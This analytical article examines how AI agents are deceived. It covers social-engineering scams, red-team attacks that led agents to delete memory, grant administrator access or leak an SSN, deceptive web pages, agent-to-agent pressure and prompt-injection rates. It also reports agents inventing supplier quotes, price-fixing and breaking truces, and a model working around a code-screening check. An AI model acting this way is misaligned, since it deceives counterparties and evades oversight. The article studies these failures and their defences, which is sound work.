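A worried relative has no reason to write orders to a computer program, so the command exposes the attacker. He et al. think Opus 4.6 detected this and treated the whole conversation as more suspect. It recognised attacks about three turns earlier on average, although it checked no more claims than before. GPT-5.4 seems either to have obeyed the commands or to have failed to recognise them as a sign of an attack. Nobody has tested these explanations directly.

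Models that resisted social engineering better also tended to resist injected commands better, so the researchers go too far in calling the two abilities independent. The same four models did worst in both versions of the Chinese test, and the two rankings of all 11 models have a correlation of about 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. Some correlation is inevitable, since the second version also contains the original scam. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 show that a model can be much better at one than the other, but a buyer can still learn something about how a model handles commands from how it handles scams.

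### How firm are SEA's rates?

GPT-5.4 was both the attacker and one of the defenders. This might have helped it defend, if it easily recognised its own style of persuasion, or hurt it, if it produced arguments that work well on itself. OpenAI's two models did best in Chinese, which fits the idea that familiarity helps the defender. But GPT-5.4 came fourth of the ten models tested in English, where the advantage should also have appeared.

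The attacker's skill matters a great deal. Attacks planned by people succeeded against Qwen3-8B 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for those planned by the best language model. A person who also ran the conversation might do even better. SEA's attacks are text only, so they leave out cloned voices and video calls.

SEA's broad ranking of models deserves more trust than its exact percentages, because some of its results don't fit together well. He and colleagues repeated two small groups of tasks three times to check that their results were stable. The attacker beat GLM-5 in 11% to 13% of these, far below the 61.8% in the main Chinese results, even though one group was at level 4. GPT-5.4's average loss of 53 yuan implies a total of about 8,500 yuan over 160 tasks, but in one published conversation it sends 8,750 yuan of the user's money. That conversation may come from a separate run.

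### Two weeks of attacks on six agents

Real attackers can try something new when a plan fails. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory, their own virtual computers and access to the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers wanted to find out which failures were possible and did not document every failed attempt, so the study gives no attack success rate.

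One attacker changed their display name to that of an agent's owner, much as customers had copied an Andon Labs employee's profile on Slack. In the channel where the two had been talking, the agent noticed that the account number was wrong and refused to cooperate. The attacker then opened a new private channel, where the agent couldn't see the earlier conversation. There the agent accepted the name without checking the account number, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the attacker administrator access.

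Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number that it had seen in an email. When the same person asked for the full email, the agent sent it with the number included.

One attack relied on a true complaint, which made it the hardest to defend against with fact-checking. An agent called Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their permission. One of them objected, then rejected each remedy as inadequate. Ash removed names from its memory, showed the researcher what it had changed, and eventually agreed to leave the server, but it refused to hand over or delete its whole memory file. Its owner ended the episode by telling Ash that the server was Ash's and that it should remove anyone who wanted it to leave. Confirming the researcher's identity and the facts would not have helped Ash, which needed to judge when it had done enough.

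The agents also passed some tests. They rejected more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands, and one refused to forge the sender of an email even when the researcher presented it as a harmless challenge.

In one case, the agents reached the right conclusion for a bad reason. A researcher emailed the two Opus agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that a thief had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents suspected social engineering and refused. They then asked the user of the allegedly stolen account whether he was really Andy, and the user said yes.

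A thief in control of the account would also have said yes, so the reply was no evidence of who controlled it. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as support, although both were relying on the same account. Seymour's check on the forged board minutes had a similar flaw.

Doug and Mira were still right to refuse. An email from an unfamiliar address is much more likely to come from an impostor than from an owner who has lost two accounts. But if the story had been true, they would have gone on obeying the thief. Shapira and colleagues point out that the agents had no trusted way to reach anyone outside those accounts. An owner could prevent this by giving the agent a second contact who can confirm that an account has been stolen.

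The impersonation, email-leak and guilt attacks all succeeded against Kimi agents, but this is weak evidence that Opus is safer, because the researchers chose which agents to attack and how. The Opus agents, Doug and Mira, also ran most of the file commands that a stranger gave them. In SEA, attacks in Chinese succeeded at nearly the same rate against the two companies' models.

### Deceptive web pages

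An attacker can also put the deception on a web page instead of talking to the agent. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source programs that let a language model operate a browser. Each ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and did 500 tasks, such as completing a survey or applying for a job. The pages encouraged the agent to do something unsafe along the way, such as granting a permission, downloading a file or entering a bank card number. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, with little difference between the programs.

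Extra steps that looked like part of the task worked 76.0% of the time, and messages that seemed to come from a trusted person or organisation worked 75.8%. Appeals to urgency worked least often, at 62.6%. When the researchers removed words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from the pages that imitated trusted organisations, the attacks succeeded about 14% less often.

Persuasion accounts for only part of the 67.5%. In an experiment with a course registration form, the agents did the unsafe thing 55.0% of the time even when the page gave no extra reason to. Adding a line saying that the steps would complete the registration raised this to 78.4%, while a line naming a different course lowered it to 48.4%. So these agents mostly filled in whatever fields were on the form, and the deception made them somewhat more likely to do so.

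The attacks succeeded less often on copies of pages from 26 real websites. This was because the more complicated pages made the agents click on the wrong things, go to other sites or crash, not because the agents were more careful.

Wu and colleagues then added a separate checker, which compares each planned action with the user's task and with known facts before the agent acts. The checker reduced attack success by 78.1% on average, which would lower a 67.5% success rate to about 15%. Agents completed 79.0% of ordinary web tasks with the checker and 81.7% without it. The checker worked about as well with the small model Qwen3-8B as with GPT-5, so the protection seems to come more from checking at the right moment than from the checking model's ability.

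Adding safety warnings to the agent's instructions helped least of the defences compared. But in SEA, similar warnings stopped almost all ordinary scams against GPT-5.4. The newer model may follow such instructions better than GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o dates from 2024, the 67.5% is also a poor guide to how browser agents perform now.

### Fake deals and fake stores

More recently, Manic (2026) reported in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* that nine models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times and bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of cases. Claude Opus never bought it. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought the deal about 42% of the time. Claude Opus would have avoided it on all 684 of its trips, so its true error rate is unlikely to be above about 0.4%.

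That low rate applies only to this deal. Fraudsters have good reason to avoid obviously fake deals, and they can now use AI to make convincing copies of real stores. Shopping agents often can't tell these copies from the originals, according to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026). Agents also fell for scams in a simulated marketplace that Microsoft built with models including GPT-5, according to OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025).

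Search results can mislead an agent before it visits a store. Android Authority, citing The Guardian, reports that scammers copied the website of Russell & Bromley after it stopped operating as an independent retailer. The scam-detection service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT's shopping results could lead users to cloned stores. An agent that trusts its search results and then checks the store's own pages for reassurance has the same problem as Doug and Mira, because the scammer controls the information it is checking.

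Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reports that the data company Spokeo found 65 fake sites imitating 60 brands, and that Podqi found more than 18% of chatbot answers pointed to fraudulent or invalid websites. An invalid address may only waste the shopper's time, so the share of answers that led to fraud could be much lower than 18%. Neither figure measures how often an agent went on to pay.

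### Agents deceiving agents

The deceiver can be another agent with its own goals. When GPT-5.6 Sol broke its own price agreement in the Arena, its rivals had had no record to check, because Sol had lied about what it would do next.

In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) tested a narrower kind of deception. One agent had to prepare a short briefing, for example about an event, and its user had not approved any release. A second agent urged it to release the briefing anyway. The first agent asked for the unauthorised release in 26 of 60 cases, and in 58 of 60 when the second agent appealed to the first agent's earlier promise to help. That promise covered preparing the briefing and getting it reviewed, but not releasing it.

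The appeal may have had less effect than those numbers suggest, because it replaced a sentence asking the agent to review the proposal on its merits, and removing that good advice could account for some of the difference. Boots also found that claiming authority made no difference, but the test could not have shown an increase, because the agents requested the unauthorised release in all 60 cases even without the claim. Both agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a very small model, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how the leading agents would behave.

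One defence told the agent where the other agent's information came from, but unauthorised requests rose from 47.5% to 76.3%. They fell to 15% when the agent also received verified evidence and instructions to compare each action with what the user had allowed. The surrounding software blocked any release the user hadn't approved, whatever the agent requested.

Agents can spread deception to each other, but they can also help each other resist it. In Shapira and colleagues' study, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to adopt rules that the researcher could secretly edit. Ash followed the edited rules, removed people from the server, and shared the rules with another agent unprompted. In contrast, Doug warned Mira that a researcher was making the same suspicious file requests to both of them. Mira had already complied but agreed to stop.

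### The missing human baseline

Wu and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Boots did not run the same tests on people, so their results don't show whether agents are easier to deceive than the people they might replace. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, according to Federal Trade Commission figures that He and colleagues cite. But nobody knows how many attempts those scams involved, so we can't calculate a success rate to compare with SEA's.

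To compare agents fairly with people, researchers could hire people as assistants and give them the same accounts, instructions and messages. The messages would need to include the legitimate requests, since people can also avoid fraud by refusing everyone. Researchers would also have to keep participants from guessing that the study was about scams, which is harder when they know they are in an experiment.

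People might do no better than agents at level 4. Fraud advice recommends phoning a relative to check a claimed emergency, and many careful people would pay once the relative confirmed it. Many people also fill in every box on a web form. Comparing people with agents at level 1 would be more revealing, because the attacker knows almost nothing and one phone call would expose the lie. Qwen3-8B lost 72.5% of its Chinese tasks at that level, and it is hard to believe that a paid human assistant would do as badly.

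## Are more capable agents harder to deceive?

Stronger models usually do better when they all face the same attacks. SEA's smallest model lost most often to the Chinese scams, and OpenAI's two models lost least often. In the vending-machine simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did badly compared with Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because it trusted its suppliers too much, according to Futurism. In one case it paid a supplier before it had a specification for the order.

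The same pattern appears in prompt injection. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions. Attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, the most capable version, compared with 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. These figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safety.)

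But capability explains only some of the differences. Sol did about as badly as its predecessor GPT-5.5, which lost 20.8% of the time. Opus 5 lost only 2.0% of the time, although Sol had beaten it at running a vending machine in the Arena. In May 2026, Anthropic released a model that was better than its predecessor at most things but much easier to deceive.

### From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model, Claude Opus 4.8, reports that it did better than Opus 4.7 on nearly every test of capability. The score rose from 9.9% to 15.5% on AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can complete a business task across many office programs, and from 51.9% to 55.8% on a test of medical conversations written by doctors.

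Vending-Bench 2 was an exception. At the highest reasoning effort, Opus 4.8 finished the simulated year with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". It also bargained badly, accepting prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

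Opus 4.8 was easier to cheat, but it was also a worse shopkeeper in general, so fraud probably accounts for only part of the $7,945 difference between the two balances. If the $9,000 membership came from one of five scored runs, it lowered the average by about $1,800, or less than a quarter of the gap. Opus 4.8 also often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena it priced a Coke well above its competitors' and did not lower the price when sales stopped, justifying this as "premium positioning".

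The thirtyfold figure may also depend heavily on one or two bad runs. If Opus 4.7 lost $100 to fraud in each of five runs, its total loss would be $500. Thirty times that is $15,000, and a single $9,000 membership would make up 60% of it. The fall in the final balance is too large to be due to luck, but the multiple could easily change if Andon Labs repeated the test.

### The training Anthropic left out

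Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. It then found that this training had contributed to misbehaviour, including dishonesty, and dropped it for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that, as a result, the new model behaved better in Vending-Bench but was more susceptible to scammers and worse at negotiating.

This explanation is plausible, since the model lost the abilities that the missing training had targeted. But Opus 4.8 differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways, and any of those differences could have affected how it dealt with suppliers. Comparing the two released models, with about five runs each in one simulated shop, can't isolate the effect of the business training. To do that, Anthropic would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the training and one without, and compare their losses to fraud.

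Opus 4.8 had not become more gullible in general. Anthropic asked its models about things that don't exist, sometimes directly and sometimes in a question worded as if they did. Opus 4.8 was the best of the models tested at rejecting the false premise with both kinds of question. It also did better than earlier Opus models at solving science problems when the user insisted on a wrong answer.

A model can often catch a factual error by comparing it with what it already knows, but it doesn't already know whether a particular wholesaler will deliver or whether a membership fee buys lower prices. A developer could therefore make a model much better at rejecting falsehoods in factual tests without making it any harder for a supplier to cheat.

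### Prompt injection in the two models

Opus 4.8 was also more vulnerable to prompt injection in most of Anthropic's tests. The table shows the results with the models' extended reasoning on and Anthropic's extra safeguards off.

| Test | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, Opus 4.7 | Successful attempts, Opus 4.8 | At least one success, Opus 4.7 | At least one success, Opus 4.8 |
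|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 2.34% | 7.03% | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.46% | 7.14% | 7.1% | 50.0% |
| Browser use | 129 | 10 | 40.0% | 31.5% | 78.3% | 62.8% |
| Tool use | 19 | 100 | – | – | 6.0% | 9.6% |

In the coding test, attackers succeeded in about 560 of 8,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and about 190 against Opus 4.7. But they succeeded at least once in almost the same number of scenarios, 23 for Opus 4.8 and 24 for Opus 4.7. In those scenarios, about one in eight attempts worked against Opus 4.8, compared with one in 26 against Opus 4.7. That difference would matter little to an attacker who can keep trying all day, but a great deal to one who risks getting caught with every attempt.

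Robustness deteriorated most clearly in computer use, where the model operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Attackers succeeded in one of the 14 scenarios with Opus 4.7 and in seven with Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally vulnerable, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in thirty.

Browser use seems to have improved, but the comparison is unfair to Opus 4.7 because professional attackers developed the attacks against it before Anthropic tried them on the other models. The security company Gray Swan ran the tool-use test with old attacks that rarely work on recent models, and Anthropic considers the results noisy.

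The missing training may have contributed to these changes, although Anthropic connects it only with the Vending-Bench results. Another possible explanation is that Opus 4.8 is less suspicious. Anthropic says it mistakes harmless text for an attack less often and better balances robustness against false alarms. A model that raises fewer alarms will let more attacks through, even if it is just as good at telling attacks from harmless text. Anthropic doesn't give either model's false-alarm rate, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from lower suspicion and how much from worse judgement.

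More reasoning before acting didn't reliably protect Opus 4.8 either. In coding, attacks succeeded less often with extended reasoning (7.0%) than without it (17.4%), but in browser use they succeeded more often with it (31.5%) than without it (17.8%).

### What Anthropic did next

When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it said it was working on training to improve the model's business skills without making it less honest. By July, its newer models resisted prompt injection much better in most settings. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, again with extended reasoning.

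| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser use | Browser use with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 0.0% | 0.43% | 5.9% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 0% |

Opus 5 was roughly ten times as resistant as Opus 4.8 in all three settings. The improvement in coding may be partly because Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker on older models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier). An attacker trained on Opus 5 would probably do better.

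Mythos 5 is a second example of a newer model that was easier to attack. In browser use, attacks succeeded about five times as often against it as against Mythos Preview. Sonnet 5, from a cheaper and less capable line of models, was about thirty times as resistant as Mythos 5. In computer use, however, Mythos 5 was more resistant than Sonnet 5. A buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the safest for browsing the web, or that a model that is safe at one kind of work is safe at another.

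The tests deliberately favor attackers. Anthropic notes that the attackers can refine their methods on the test scenarios and make many attempts, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target agent works and risks detection with each try. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often attacks on a company's agent will succeed.

Anthropic's progress on fraud is less clear. The Opus 5 system card no longer lists Vending-Bench among its tests. In Andon Labs' own tests, Opus 5 earned far more than Opus 4.8, but TechRepublic reported that it also invented supplier quotes, broke truces and ignored refunds. We would expect similar results if Anthropic had simply brought back the old business training. But Opus 5 was a stronger model overall, and it could have learned the same habits from other training.

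### Four proposed causes

Researchers and developers have proposed several reasons why capable agents fall for tricks, and each would call for a different remedy. The table includes measured results from the studies in earlier sections where available.

| Proposed cause | Remedy | Measured effect | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to be helpful | Training against deceivers | Attack success against SEA's small trained model fell from 84.3% to 38.8% | Legitimate requests completed fell from 100% to 87.5% |
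| No way to confirm a claim | A required check before each action | Successful attacks on browser agents fell by 78.1% | Ordinary tasks completed fell from 81.7% to 79.0% |
| No way to confirm a claim | Confirmation through a trusted channel | No rate | Delay |
| Judging each request alone | Spending limits and human approval | Individual cases, but no rate | Delay and staff time |
| Forgetting | Records kept outside the model's memory | Individual cases, but no rate | Work to build and maintain them |

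### Training to be helpful

Developers train a chatbot to satisfy the person it is talking to. That works well when that person is the user, but an agent also talks to suppliers, customers and strangers, whose interests may conflict with the user's. Andon Labs' agents often gave things away to please whoever was asking.

Opus 4.8 provides some evidence that eagerness to help is part of the problem. When Anthropic gave it harmful computer tasks, such as collecting data on people without authorisation, it refused 81.7% of 224 attempts, compared with 89.3% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to a greater willingness to start a task without considering what it might be for. However, Opus 4.8 refused malicious coding requests more often than Opus 4.7 did (95.1% compared with 91.2%).

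Helpfulness also can't explain much of the difference in fraud losses, because Anthropic trained both models to be helpful. It may explain why agents in general agree too readily, but something else must have made Opus 4.8 so much worse at dealing with dishonest wholesalers. The obvious remedy for an overly agreeable agent is to train it against deceivers. The main danger of this training, apart from extra refusals, is that the agent also learns to deceive.

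### No way to confirm a claim

An agent that can't find out who is writing to it has to guess. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study had this problem because they had no trusted contact outside the accounts that an attacker might control.

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had the same tools and dealt with the same kinds of supplier in Vending-Bench 2, but one lost thirty times as much as the other. SEA's agents also had phones and search tools but seldom used them to check a story. Giving an agent a way to confirm claims will therefore do little good if the agent can decide not to use it.

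A café owner could take that decision away from the agent by having the payment system hold any payment to a new supplier or a changed bank account until the owner confirms it from their own phone. The owner has to register that phone in advance, because if the agent uses a number from the suspicious email, the fraudster will answer, as the accomplices did at SEA's hardest level.

This confirmation delays payments. If the owner takes four hours to reply, an honest new dairy waits four hours for its money, and the café may run out of milk. Regular payments to known accounts could go through at once, so the delay would mostly affect new suppliers.

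Anthropic's software runs detectors called probes on the text that a web page or other tool returns, and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. A setting called auto mode adds a second program that blocks potentially dangerous actions. In Anthropic's tests with auto mode on, one of 1,290 browser attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8, and none succeeded against Mythos 5.

So the software around the model can matter more than the model itself. Mythos 5 was far more vulnerable than Sonnet 5 to browser attacks without these protections, but no attack succeeded against either model when they were in place. The protection was much weaker in computer use, where probes alone reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 only from 7.1% to 5.1%.

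These results probably don't carry over to ordinary fraud. A wholesaler's offer of an overpriced membership contains no injected instruction for the probes to detect. The second program could block the payment, but paying suppliers is a large part of a shop agent's job. To identify this payment as dangerous, the program would need information about the supplier or the usual price.

A capable agent may also work around a check that gets in its way. While testing an early version of Opus 5, Anthropic found that a program for screening code changes had wrongly blocked the model's work. The model ran its own copy of the program on parts of its text to find what triggered the block, then avoided the trigger. Attempts to get around safety programs or network restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs Anthropic monitored. Still, the example shows why an agent should not control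 the check on its own payments, and why false alarms can do more harm than a few minutes' delay.

### Judging each request alone

A fraudster can split a large request into small ones. An agent that would refuse to pay $5,000 might agree to a $50 deposit, then a delivery charge, then a larger deposit to release the goods.

Anthropic's election tests offer some indirect evidence that gradual pressure works. Opus 5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests sent as single messages. In 120 longer conversations, in which a simulated user gradually escalated, it responded appropriately 91% of the time. The two tests covered different requests, and the users were seeking help to mislead voters, not trying to take the agent's money. A better test would have a fraudster ask some agents for $5,000 at once and others for the same amount in ten steps.

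The $9,000 membership is evidence against this explanation. Opus 4.8 started the year with $500 and sold snacks from one machine, so it had good reason to reject such a fee even without piecing together a long pattern of small requests from the supplier.

A spending limit protects the user even if the agent never notices the pattern, but it has to cover total spending. At SEA's hardest level, DeepSeek-v4 sent $6,550 in six payments, an average of about $1,090. A $2,000 limit on each payment might not have stopped any of them, but a $2,000 weekly limit on total payments to new recipients would have stopped at least $4,550 if all six came within a week.

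The owner can approve legitimate purchases above the limit. Suppose checking a payment takes $5 of the owner's time, and one in a hundred payments to new suppliers is fraudulent. If the owner would catch every fraud and otherwise lose the whole payment, checking is worthwhile for payments above $500, because 1% of $500 is $5. Checking a $20 payment would cost $5 to prevent an average loss of 20 cents.

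These numbers apply only if the person checking wants to protect the money and pays attention. The reporter who approved Claudius's PlayStation had little reason to protect the money, and an owner who has to approve fifty harmless payments a day may start approving them without reading them.

### Forgetting over long runs

An agent that forgets an earlier warning can be deceived by the same supplier twice. Opus 4.8's memory in Vending-Bench seems to have been poor. The model rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times in a run and kept around a dozen overlapping notes, including two files called "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN".

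Andon Labs suspects too much reasoning made this worse. At the highest effort, Opus 4.8 generated about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7. The software therefore had to condense the agent's history more than twice as often, and each time the agent could lose information about its suppliers.

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Opus 4.8 did better at a lower effort level, where it produced about as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7, but it still earned less than Opus 4.7. It was also more vulnerable to prompt injection in coding and computer use, which don't require it to remember a year of business. To find out how much forgetting contributes to losses from fraud, Andon Labs could compare how much money Opus 4.8 lost to dishonest wholesalers at the two effort levels.

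A record of what each past supplier promised and delivered would at least prevent repeat frauds. The payment software could show the supplier's record before every order, so the agent wouldn't have to remember to look it up. The record wouldn't help with a fraudster the agent had never dealt with, and a false entry could mislead the agent for months. Entries should come from bank and delivery records where possible, since Claudius's own notes once included a meeting that never took place.

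### Resisting lies without telling them

Opus 4.7 resisted fraudulent wholesalers far better than Opus 4.8 did, but it lied to honest ones. It would be discouraging if developers could make agents resist fraud only by accepting that they will also lie to honest businesses.

Training could make an agent both harder to scam and more dishonest. Suppose a developer trains an agent in a simulated market and rewards it for profit. Avoiding a $500 scam and cheating an honest supplier out of $500 improve the agent's balance by the same amount, so the training encourages both. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 this way, the model's dishonesty would not be surprising.

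Different rewards would teach a model to detect deception without encouraging it to deceive. He and colleagues rewarded their small model for checking claims, so it would have got no reward for lying to a supplier. A model that learns to recognise a false quote presumably also learns how to write one, but it need not use that knowledge, just as bank investigators know how fraud works and mostly don't commit it. The training needs to reward the model for recognising deception and penalise it for deceiving others.

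Some honest agents have done well in business. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena*. The article relays a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the results come from Andon Labs. Andon Labs also reports that GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to fix prices in its five games against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Astra later did even better in the single-player test, apparently without lying.

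These results are good evidence that an agent can make money without lying. They are weaker evidence that an agent can resist deception without learning to deceive, because a final balance doesn't show how much the agent lost to fraud. GPT-5.5 was also about ten times as vulnerable to prompt injection as Opus 5, which did lie.

Claude Fable 5 returned to dishonesty, inventing quotes and engaging in price-fixing, but it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort. It also drew some odd moral distinctions, since Andon Labs tried to get it to commit insurance fraud and couldn't. The company speculates that Fable 5 avoided misconduct that was easy to detect rather than misconduct that did the most harm.

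A model that is honest with its users may still deceive others. Anthropic rated Opus 5 its most aligned model so far, meaning the closest to behaving as the company intended, and found it no worse than other recent models on most measures of misleading users. But it invented quotes when dealing with simulated suppliers. A developer that tests only how truthfully a model answers its users could miss the dishonesty that business training produces.

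Andon Labs could test for both problems by publishing, beside each balance, how much money the agent lost to dishonest suppliers and how many lies it told to honest ones. It already has some of this data, since it compared the fraud losses of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A developer could then train one copy of a model for profit and another to spot fraud, and use these figures to check whether the second copy became harder to deceive without becoming dishonest itself.

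The developer would also have to check that the agent isn't too suspicious. Claude Fable 5.2 paid about 40% more than other agents for its goods, partly because it was wary, though 新智元 notes that some of this wariness was justified. At that rate, stock that costs another agent $5,000 would cost it $7,000, even if every supplier were honest.

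## How much do tools change a score?

An agent's harness includes its tools and the checks and spending limits that protect it. A tester can add or remove any of these without changing the model, so the same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark.

Some tools supply an ability that the model lacks. A language model will probably make a mistake if it adds up ten thousand sales records by reasoning alone, but it can write a short program that gets the total right. Other tools supply information that the user wants the agent to look up, such as a wholesaler's current price. A search tool can also let the agent avoid the test by looking up the answers, if somebody has posted them online with the questions.

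A tool that is harmless in one test can invalidate the results of another. In ProgramBench, which Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 5, an agent gets a working program and its documentation and must write code that behaves the same way. The original programs are open-source, so an agent with internet access could download their code. The rules forbid internet access and software that turns a finished program back into readable code.

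### What tools add on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, and some of the questions include images. The Center for AI Safety created it with Scale AI, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. The questions are meant to be hard even for specialists and impossible to answer with a quick internet search.

Anthropic runs the exam both with and without tools. The tools let the model search the web, open pages and run code; without them, it can only reason and answer. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the answers.

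The table shows scores that Anthropic published. The Mythos Preview scores come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of the company's report on that model.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5% | 63.9% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
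| GPT-6 Astra | – | 57.2% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 65.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 67.7% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 74.2% | – |

Tools added about eight points for each of the four models scored both with and without them. With tools, Opus 5 answered about 210 more questions correctly, or roughly a fifth of those it got wrong without them. It still missed more than a third of the exam with web access, so the questions seem to be hard to look up, as intended.

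Anthropic switched on search and code execution together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. A third run with code but no search would separate their effects. In the runs with tools, Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens on a question and Opus 5 only 1 million, so their identical scores of 64.7% don't mean they are equally good at using tools.

Among the newest models, Anthropic's comparison omits Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and gives only tools-allowed scores for the rest. This makes it hard to tell whether Fable 5.2's 8.6-point gain over Fable 5.1 comes from more knowledge, better reasoning or better searching. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 uses tools more efficiently, so better searching is a plausible explanation. Subtracting the usual eight points would give Fable 5.2 about 66% without tools, but this assumes tools help it no more than they helped the older models.

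Astra's 57.2% is surprisingly low, slightly below the score of the much weaker Opus 4.8. Without a no-tools score, we can't tell whether Astra did badly on the questions themselves or used the tools poorly.

### How two models swap places

Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam by 6.7 points when neither had tools and by 6.0 points when both did. But Opus 4.8 with tools scored 57.9%, which is 1.4 points higher than the 56.5% Fable 5 scored without them. A buyer who saw only those two scores, and didn't know that only Opus 4.8 had tools, could wrongly conclude that it was ahead.

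Tools added 8.1 points to Opus 4.8's score, more than Fable 5's 6.7-point lead without them, so comparing Opus 4.8 with tools to Fable 5 without tools reverses their order. Leading models are often closer together than that, so a mixed comparison can easily put the wrong one first. The same mistake would put Astra, at 57.2%, ahead of Fable 5.

Buyers have many chances to make this mistake. Zoom complains that the official ranking leaves out agents with tools, and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all get the exam's current best score wrong when asked. Zoom is promoting its own ranking, but its complaint about mixed settings is fair. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* also now lists a newer version of the exam, HLE-Diamond, in the company's main index and the original among its legacy tests. Scores on the two versions aren't interchangeable, even when the tools are the same.

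### Keeping the answers out of reach

Online discussions of famous benchmarks sometimes include questions with their answers. An agent that searches the web for part of a question may find one of these pages, even if it isn't trying to cheat.

Anthropic blocks the pages it knows about that discuss the exam in both the search tool and the tool that opens pages, because blocking only the search tool would still let an agent open an address it already knew or found as a link elsewhere. A blocklist misses pages that nobody has noticed, so Opus 4.8 also reads the record of every run and flags any in which the agent seems to have found the answer on a page about the exam. Anthropic marks confirmed cases as wrong, which may be slightly too harsh because the model might have solved some of those questions anyway.

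In February, Anthropic (2026) lowered the tools-allowed score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector found three more cases of cheating. Three questions out of 2,500 make up 0.12 points. Leaked answers would have had to go undetected about 200 times to explain a gain of eight points, so they probably account for little of it. But the reviewers can catch only what appears in the record, so they would miss a model recalling an answer from its training data, although that could raise the no-tools score too.

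### Mathematics and science

Running code made almost no difference to Opus 5's score on ArXivMath, a benchmark of problems taken from recent research papers. Anthropic used the 49 problems from June 2026 and gave the model four tries at each, for a total of 196 answers. The model got 178 right (90.8%) without tools and 179 (91.3%) with them.

The model got only 18 answers wrong without tools, so there was little room for improvement. Many research problems also depend on finding the right argument, and fast calculation doesn't help much with that. Opus 5 needed no tools at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad either. It wrote four proofs for each of the six problems, and a panel of three AI models accepted all 24. Human experts then graded one proof per problem and gave each full marks.

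FrontierBench has 74 tasks, including some in computational biology, physics simulation and computer-aided design. The agent works through a command line, where it can run programs and see their output. Opus 5 scored 44.4% in Anthropic's own runs. Tools matter most in tests like this, where nobody reports a score without them because a model can't complete a simulation task if it can't run the simulation.

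### The same model in a different harness

Two testers that both allow tools may still use different harnesses. Harbor, an outside tester, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierBench in OpenAI's Codex, where it scored 34.4%. Anthropic ran the same model in mini-SWE-agent, a simpler harness that it also used for its own models, and got 37.5%. Sol therefore did no better in its maker's harness than in one a competitor had chosen, though the difference is only about two tasks and the testers' computers may also have differed.

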